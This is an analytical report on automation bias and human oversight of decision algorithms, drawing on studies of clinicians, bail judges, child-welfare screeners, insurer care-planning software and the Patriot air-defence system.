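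In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions without help and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when the model's answer had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made physicians who had been wrong more likely to adopt correct advice, from 34% to 77%.

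Physicians seem to have treated a citation as evidence for the answer whether the answer was right or wrong. But answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, such as plausibility, so the citation may not account for the whole difference.

### Reported trust and acceptance

Operators' trust in an output does not necessarily show whether they will accept it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both trust and acceptance in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 21 short cases to 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

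Operators trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also did not accept 112 of the 680 correct ones.

Operators may accept recommendations they trust less partly because trust is a matter of degree, while acceptance is a yes-or-no choice. If a nurse accepts any recommendation that she trusts at 4 or above, her trust can fall from 5 to 4 without changing her decision. The results are also averages, so they don't show whether the same people distrusted a recommendation and accepted it.

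The study was a small pilot with participants from an online panel, and nobody independently checked their professional credentials. Half the participants had 45 seconds for each case, and the researchers counted 50 missed decisions as rejections. Excluding these raises the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations only slightly, to 52%.

Trust can also be a poor guide to how much people check. In the second capsule experiment, the students who saw the aid fail early reported a sharp drop in trust, which recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. But they didn't check less as their trust returned. They opened an average of 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early failure.

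In the heart-sound trial, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. A hospital that relied on its doctors' trust ratings to detect a broken system would have had little warning.

### When deferring is reasonable

One objection to all this research is that following a usually accurate system is sensible, and researchers call it bias only because they know which outputs were wrong. Suppose a system is right in 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an operator working alone is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent.

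| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right alone | 760 | 40 |
| Operator wrong alone | 190 | 10 |

The operator and the system disagree in 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of them. If the operator knows nothing else about these cases, she should accept the system's answer every time. She would then gain 190 correct answers and lose 40. A researcher who studied only those 40 cases would see the operator repeatedly abandon a correct judgement, although no other policy available to her would do better.

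Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that experts who drop their own assessment may simply lack confidence in it. They reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how unsure the operator feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the AI's training data included too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to the AI because it has usually been right.

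This example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the output before anyone knew how the loan would turn out. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest checking whether trust is well calibrated by looking at whether the resulting decisions were correct. This test is less convincing if it means looking at individual errors, since even the best policy in the table produces 40 errors.

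The objection is strongest when the operator knows only that her judgment differs from the system's output. If she has specific evidence against the output, she should weigh it against the system's record. If the system is right 95% of the time, the odds that its output is correct are 19:1 before she considers that evidence. A sign that is twice as common when the system is wrong as when it is right lowers the odds to 19:2, so she should still follow the system. She should override it if the sign is 100 times as common when the system is wrong, because the odds are then 19:100.

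The readings in the space capsule clearly contradicted the aid, so a student who understood them had no good reason to follow it. The students also had little reason not to look at the readings, because checking most faults took only a few clicks and the researchers had told them to check. Not looking would be easier to defend if the time spent checking outweighed the harm from the errors it prevented.

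The participants in the heart-sound trial had a better reason to accept wrong outputs. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80% of the sounds. If the AI is 96% accurate and its mistakes are independent of hers, she should disagree with it about 2 sounds in 10. If the AI then becomes wrong about every sound, she will disagree with it about 8 in 10. She can tell from the increase that either she or the AI has become less accurate, but not which. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and they rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, so they understandably doubted themselves.

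### Telling bias from reasonable deference

Researchers can tell whether an output misled someone only if they know what that person would have decided without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model, whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis with AI matched the model's wrong one. But the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong in 81 of the 93. The diagnosis changed from right to wrong in only 12, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the model's influence.

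Even some of those 12 may be due to ordinary inconsistency, because a pathologist can diagnose the same case differently the second time without any AI. A group that made both diagnoses unaided would show how often this happens.

Researchers also have to count the cases in which deferring helped. The pathology experts in Rosbach's experiment made 38 estimates worse by following the AI and 29 better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So they sometimes gave up good judgements, but the experiment doesn't establish that deferring made them less accurate overall. In the study of 46 physicians, some gave up correct answers because of the model's advice, but the group gained more correct answers than it lost.

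The balance depends on how often the system is wrong. Choudhury and colleagues made 11 of 21 recommendations wrong, and in the ChatGPT trial, half of one group's cases contained errors. Such high error rates give researchers enough wrong outputs to study, which a realistic rate might not, but they can't show whether people accept too many outputs from a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

Experimenters can also vary the system's accuracy and tell participants how accurate it is. Someone who defers for good reasons should defer less when the system is less accurate, and should stop when her own evidence is strong enough. If she defers just as often to a poor system, its accuracy can't be why she defers.

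None of these comparisons shows whether someone who followed a wrong output had considered the contrary evidence. Finding this out requires the methods of the capsule experiments, which recorded what people opened, how long they looked at it and what they could report afterwards.

### Losing the skill to check

Deferring to an accurate system may be reasonable in each case and still make an operator worse at catching its errors later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators keep their skills by using them, which they rarely do in a well-automated plant. When they do have to take over, something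 unusual has probably happened, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running the process by hand. Their successors might never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

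In the first capsule experiment, students worked with the aid for three blocks and then had to manage without it. Those who had carried out the repairs themselves had become better at keeping the capsule stable by hand, while those whose aid had made the repairs had become slightly worse. No group lost any ability to diagnose faults, even though the aid had been supplying the diagnoses. The experiment lasted only a few hours, too short to show how a skill fades over months.

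The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 patients) to 22.4% (of 648).

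A fall of six percentage points would matter for patients, because doctors remove adenomas to prevent cancer. But the study compared different patients at different times and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped show whether detection was falling anyway.

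Even if the AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for the marker on the screen and searched less carefully without it. If so, their detection could recover quickly once they stopped using AI. The study didn't follow them through a later period without AI to test this.

The result also has to be weighed against the AI's benefit while it is in use. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always has working AI might therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors have become worse at finding them alone. The loss of skill would matter when the software fails or misses something, or when a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

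Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors to judge each case before they see the AI's answer might help preserve their skills, even though it didn't make them more accurate in the heart-sound trial. Testing this would mean following doctors for much longer than it takes to judge 40 heart sounds and measuring how well they do without the AI.

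## When operators override an output, are they usually right?

An operator who never overrides an output repeats all of the system's mistakes. Overriding helps only if she does it mostly when the output is wrong, and this is often hard to check because her decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him instead. Nobody can find out whether he would have fled or committed a crime if released, so nobody knows whether she was right. When she releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court does find out whether he flees or commits a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes (the "labels") exist only for people whom judges selected for release.

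The missing outcomes can determine whether a judge's overrides helped or hurt. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, 70 of whom both would release. Of the ten whom only the judge releases, four miss court or commit a crime. She detains ten others whom the algorithm would have released. If six of them would have missed court or committed a crime, her overrides prevented two failures overall. If only two would have, her overrides added two. The court's records would be the same in both cases because those ten were detained. Randomly varying whether judges see a score, as the trial in Dane County did, doesn't reveal what detained defendants would have done either.

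A judge may also override the algorithm only because her decision threshold differs from the county's. To measure how well she judges risk, researchers have to compare her with it at the same release rate, as in the example.

### Using the court's rota

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

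To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers used the court's rota. Judges took turns in a court that ran day and night, so chance largely determined which judge a person got among those arrested at the same time and place. Strict and lenient judges on comparable shifts should therefore have received similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases show how some of the people the strict judges detained would have behaved.

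If a judge releases everyone below a certain score, her cases show how often that group misses court or is arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. The algorithm would have the same misconduct rate if it released the same group. Where judges released fewer people, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. They estimated a rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the algorithm would release. The judges released a similar share, 83%, but the misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%.

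This method assumes that cases were assigned to judges effectively at random. The researchers found no sign that particular judges received particular kinds of defendant, at least on the characteristics they could observe. The method also assumes that the line is a fair guide to the defendants whom even lenient judges detained. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or the worst about everyone beyond that, their main result hardly changed. Without the rota, the same records would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

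The comparison is fair only if the judges and the algorithm have the same aim. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and got almost the same result.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

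For about 90% of the judges, the misconduct rate among the people they released was higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rate. On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

Releasing everyone would also have produced a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than the judges did, which Angelova and colleagues call surprising, but the total amount of misconduct would have been higher. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 missed court or were arrested again before their case ended. If the judges had released all 100, about 15 would have done so.

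The 90% figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes. A judge can be right to override in many cases and still do worse overall than if she had never overridden.

It's less certain that the other 10% beat the algorithm. The estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero. The differences between judges seem real, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to confidently identify the best ones and let only them override the tool. The city's tool was also a simple points system, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated model that used the same inputs.

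### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The division is rough, because the stronger group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did worse.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, though the study did not firmly establish why.

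The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that a judge had and the algorithm didn't use. To test this, the researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from the information that the judges and the algorithm shared. If the judges had followed these models, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. In fact, the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse. The weaker judges resemble the clinicians in Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study, who usually did worse than a formula based on their own judgments.

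Both groups received the same kind of report on each defendant. The weaker judges were harder than the stronger ones on people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although these facts barely predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people with an aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer, such as a threat to the community, even though these facts did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic facts such as race.

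Some private information comes from other cases. Judges occasionally heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the arrest was almost irrelevant to the next defendant's risk. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions were mainly of defendants the algorithm rated as low-risk and of non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points across all judges. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had reacted to a vivid event and hadn't learned anything lasting about risk.

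The stronger judges also ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often, while the weaker ones more often set money bail. Angelova and colleagues treat this as another use of private information, since a judge has to know about a defendant's needs or finances to set such conditions well. But if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from its effect on defendants after release, not from better choices about whom to release.

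### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Evidence from child welfare screeners in Allegheny County is more favourable to human discretion. Some time after the county introduced its screening tool, a fault was discovered that had distorted some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros for some facts, including parts of families' child welfare history, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory screen-in" label, which a screener could override only with a supervisor's approval.

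De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners sent an investigator for 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label, but for only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. So they overrode wrong labels more often than labels overall, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

Screeners were better at noticing when the score understated the danger. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate referrals that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score was displayed.

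These comparisons use the model's corrected score as the standard, but that score can also be wrong about a child. Investigators' decisions provide some independent evidence, because investigators never see the score. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Selective labels affect this comparison too, because nobody investigated the families that screeners had turned away.

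Screeners could have done all this without noticing anything wrong with the tool. They had heard the caller and could read the county's records, so they may have judged the family on that evidence and given the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records mattered a great deal, and that having learned the job before the tool existed probably helped the screeners.

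Newer staff may not have this advantage. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before they had the tool. If newer workers rely more on the score, they may be less likely to notice when it is wrong, though the study doesn't show that they made worse decisions, since most scores may be sound.

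In Allegheny, the tool had sometimes lost facts that were still in the file, so any screener who read the file could make up for the loss. The bail algorithm's data were mostly correct, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting people's behaviour more accurately.

### Race and screening decisions

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with a hypothetical policy of relying on the tool alone and investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They reported that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 20 percentage points under this policy and 9 points in the screeners' actual decisions.

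The county supplied corrected data shortly before the paper was presented. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation with the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and still found that workers narrowed the racial gap.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
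|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Screeners with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Judged by the outcomes that the tool predicts, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners in the original data (right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate.

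The county never based decisions on the tool alone, and the gap in the hypothetical policy depends on the cut-off. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores high enough for the mandatory label. Investigating only these children would have produced a gap of 11.7 points, but it would also have meant investigating far fewer children than the screeners did.

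Interviews and observation suggest how screeners narrowed the gap. They looked at the whole referral and discounted records that seemed irrelevant. GroupLens' blog post of the same title (2022) describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who thought that a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant to the family's present situation. If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring such records will narrow the gap. Whether this also improves the decision depends on whether an old conviction helps predict danger to the child. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the two groups of children may face different levels of risk.

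The tool looks better when screeners who had it are compared with screeners before its introduction, as in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Referrals involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Most of these referrals had "screen in" as the default, so the gap shrank most where the tool most restricted screeners' discretion. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, and the study relies on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without it.

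The two results are compatible. Screeners with the tool seem to have treated Black and white families more alike than either the tool or the screeners would have alone. Outside Allegheny, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills, also found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, but very few of the children in that experiment were Black.

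### Leniency towards young defendants

Whether the Virginia judges were right to be lenient towards young defendants with high scores depends on what sentences are for. Their leniency would look like a mistake if the only purpose were to prevent further crime, because young people reoffend more often. But many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and that prison would do him more harm. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". They found that introducing the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

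Judges' sentences alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a young defendant has a 50% risk of reoffending. One judge wrongly believes his risk is 30% and takes a year off his sentence. Another accepts the 50%, thinks he deserves less punishment because of his age, and also takes off a year. Better information about reoffending might change the first judge's mind but would give the second no reason to change hers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask judges for their risk estimates as well as observe their sentences.

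Whether an override is right depends partly on which aims the law allows. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several aims in sentencing, whereas the bail judges they studied could lawfully pursue only one. A lenient sentence for a young offender can therefore be legitimate even if it increases crime. A bail judge who detained people for refusing to admit guilt, however, would be breaking the rules. A consistent pattern of overrides also does not always reflect a defensible aim. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

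Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Allegheny, where screeners' aims differed from the outcomes the tool predicts. Judging their decisions by later removals therefore counts some deliberate choices as errors.

### When overriding adds value

An override is most clearly justified when the operator knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as the broken leg in Paul Meehl's example. Having extra facts isn't enough, though, since the weaker bail judges had plenty and made worse decisions by using them. The research from other fields that Angelova and colleagues review is also mixed. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know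 when the guidelines don't fit. If a fact is repeatedly useful, the developer can add it to the model, which gives operators one less reason to override.

Operators can also correct a fault if they can see it. Allegheny's screeners could compare a score with the family's records, and most had practice reading such records. A fault in how a model weighs its inputs would be much harder to spot, because every fact on the screen would be correct. Someone who dismisses alerts by the hundred is technically overriding each one, but she can't have time to check them for faults.

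Learning to override well is hard without feedback, and selective labels distort the feedback operators get. A bail judge may hear that a defendant she released committed a crime, but never that one she detained would have behaved well. So she learns to be cautious whether or not caution is justified. Allegheny's screeners got even less feedback. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they didn't learn what happened to any of the families, whether they screened them in or out. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who then committed misconduct. They didn't test this, and it would still leave out detained defendants.

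Finally, the operator and the institution have to agree on what the decision is for. An institution could ask operators to record whether they overrode an output because they thought the estimate was wrong or because they objected to acting on it. It could then check the first kind of override against outcomes, where outcomes exist. It would have to settle the second kind by argument, because outcomes cannot show, for example, how much a defendant's youth should count.

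## How does the workplace shape what an output means?

How an operator acts on an output also depends on what happens to her if she departs from it. Suppose a judge's screen shows the recommendation "release without money bail". It is advice if she can ignore it without consequence. It is a default if release goes ahead unless she gives a reason against it, and close to an order if she could lose her job for departing from it. It is also a defence against blame if she can point to it after a defendant she released commits a crime.

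### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation like this to a risk score that judges already had. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. Researchers can rarely do this, because institutions usually introduce the two together.

After an arrest, a pretrial officer answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant's charge, record and circumstances, and added up the points (the questions are reprinted in *Who decides?*, McKay, 2025). The officer then phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Judges heard whether the defendant's risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the number of points. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended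 release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The levels were still calculated the same way.

The cut-off was a policy choice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases before the law. Albright calculates that a legislature wanting to match that practice would have recommended release without money bail for scores below 4, not below 14.

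After the law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges' decisions hardly changed for high-risk defendants, who were the comparison group. Some of the rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before.

Albright therefore looked at defendants near the cut-off. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Judges heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the upper group, and more of the upper group had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, equal to about 40% of the 16% rate of avoiding money bail among defendants who scored 14. Albright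 estimates that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the remaining cases gives an effect of 30% to 40%.

She also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

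The period before the law lasted less than three months, so the 6.5-point figure is imprecise. The law, which had about 110 sections, also changed more than bail. For example, it required police to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests. Albright left those offences out so that a change in who was in jail wouldn't distort the comparison.

### The cost of a mistake

The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. Albright's explanation is that it made a mistake less costly to the judge. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

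probability of misconduct × cost of misconduct > probability of detention × cost of detention

The probability of misconduct is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail. The probability of detention is the chance that he will stay in jail if the judge sets money bail. In the model, either outcome damages the judge's reputation. The model assumes that her reputation does not suffer if a defendant posts bail and then commits a crime, because she was strict with him.

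Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a judge receives 1 unit of criticism for each detention and 5 for each release that goes wrong. Setting money bail then brings her 0.5 units of criticism on average, so she will prefer it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the criticism she would face for a release that goes wrong, her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

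The Kentucky results are evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges. They are weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendations because of concern about blame. Judges may have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing was less trouble than giving a reason for disagreeing. Either motive would also have increased releases without any change in the predictions.

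A recommendation can also expose a judge to more blame. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. If a recommendation to detain increases the blame for a release that goes wrong, judges are likely to follow it more closely when voters are paying attention.

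In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that electoral scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

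An approaching election has no bearing on whether a defendant will come to court, so the timing is consistent with judges wanting to avoid blame. But a judge might also become stricter with everyone before an election, and her decisions would then match more of the detention recommendations even if she ignored the algorithm. The two explanations differ on defendants whom the algorithm would release. A judge who is stricter with everyone should detain more of them too, whereas a judge who follows the algorithm to avoid blame has less reason to.

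Blame may also explain some behaviour that looks like poor reasoning about risk. The weaker bail judges in the previous section detained more people after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. Albright suggests that such an arrest could increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. If so, the judges may have known that the next defendant was no more dangerous than before, but worried more about being blamed for releasing him.

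### Who has to explain a departure

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. After the law, they still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants for whom the recommendation was no money bail. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to depart from a high-risk default.

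Britain's Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which suggests actions to officials, including enforcement against adults and children. The Home Office told the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, that the tool applies rules to its records and recommends which action to consider next. This lets caseworkers spend less time searching for a suitable case. According to Eastern Eye (2024), the government insists that an official reviews every recommendation, while critics fear that caseworkers will simply approve them. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025, asks the regulator to examine how this tool and another process migrants' data.

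Even when an official must review every recommendation, disagreeing can take more work than agreeing. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes of writing, an official who leans slightly towards rejection has a reason to accept. The files will also contain explanations only for rejections, so a manager who audits them can question why an official disagreed but can't see why she agreed. An agency could avoid this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, or for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

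Making overrides harder may still be sensible where most of them do harm, as they seem to have done among the bail judges in the previous section. But the stronger and weaker judges in that study overrode the algorithm about equally often. Requiring a written explanation would take the same time from both groups, and it would improve decisions only if it discouraged bad overrides more than good ones. It might do so if operators find bad overrides harder to justify in writing, but a judge who wrongly thinks that a defendant without a telephone is likely to flee can write that down as easily as a sound reason.

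People who review a tool's suggestions also miss cases the tool doesn't flag. An immigration official who carefully checks each suggested action may never open the file of someone whose case the rules didn't flag.

### Targets for staff

An employer can make a prediction much more influential by judging staff on how closely their decisions match it. This is one of the allegations about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the largest American health insurer.

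The program estimates how many days of care a new patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter, which is critical of the insurers, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denies that the program decides coverage. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the program helps staff suggest care and plan a patient's next step (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

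For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. Patients with similar records recover at different speeds, so even an excellent estimate would often be wrong by several days. If the alleged target applied to each patient, an employee could meet it only by treating the estimate as a limit or a quota. If it applied to her average across many patients, she could let one patient stay longer but would have to shorten someone else's stay to compensate.

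Such a target would also make the records unreliable evidence of the program's accuracy. If staff end stays on the day the program predicts, the records will match its predictions. A later version trained on those records would predict how long the insurer pays for care, which may differ from how long patients need it.

The dispute has been in a federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the plaintiffs say the insurer used the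 program instead.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined all the coordinators who recommend care after a hospital stay, going back to November 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company had already produced such documents for the medical directors involved in nursing home claims. The coordinators' records matter because medical directors could make every final decision, as the company says, and still rely on recommendations from staff who had a target to meet.

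The order also cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This can't show whether the program, a target or another policy change caused the increase. The figure most often quoted against the program, a 90% error rate, is even weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that rate because about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are little evidence about the other 9,980, especially since patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

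No court has decided whether the insurer used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Training and doctrine

Standing instructions and drill shape how military operators treat an output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American air defence systems with very similar functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can track an aircraft or missile and classify it as friendly, unknown or hostile. Both have a mode in which the crew decides whether to fire and another in which the system fires automatically unless someone stops it.

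The Army preferred speed, so its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode for the Patriot missile defence system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics of the training said it relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice using their judgement. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. In some of these incidents the system wasn't in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. The operator's approval was supposed to be a safeguard, but training and doctrine had taught crews to react quickly and trust the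 system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board blamed a series of human and technical failures, including the system's displays, software and operating philosophy.

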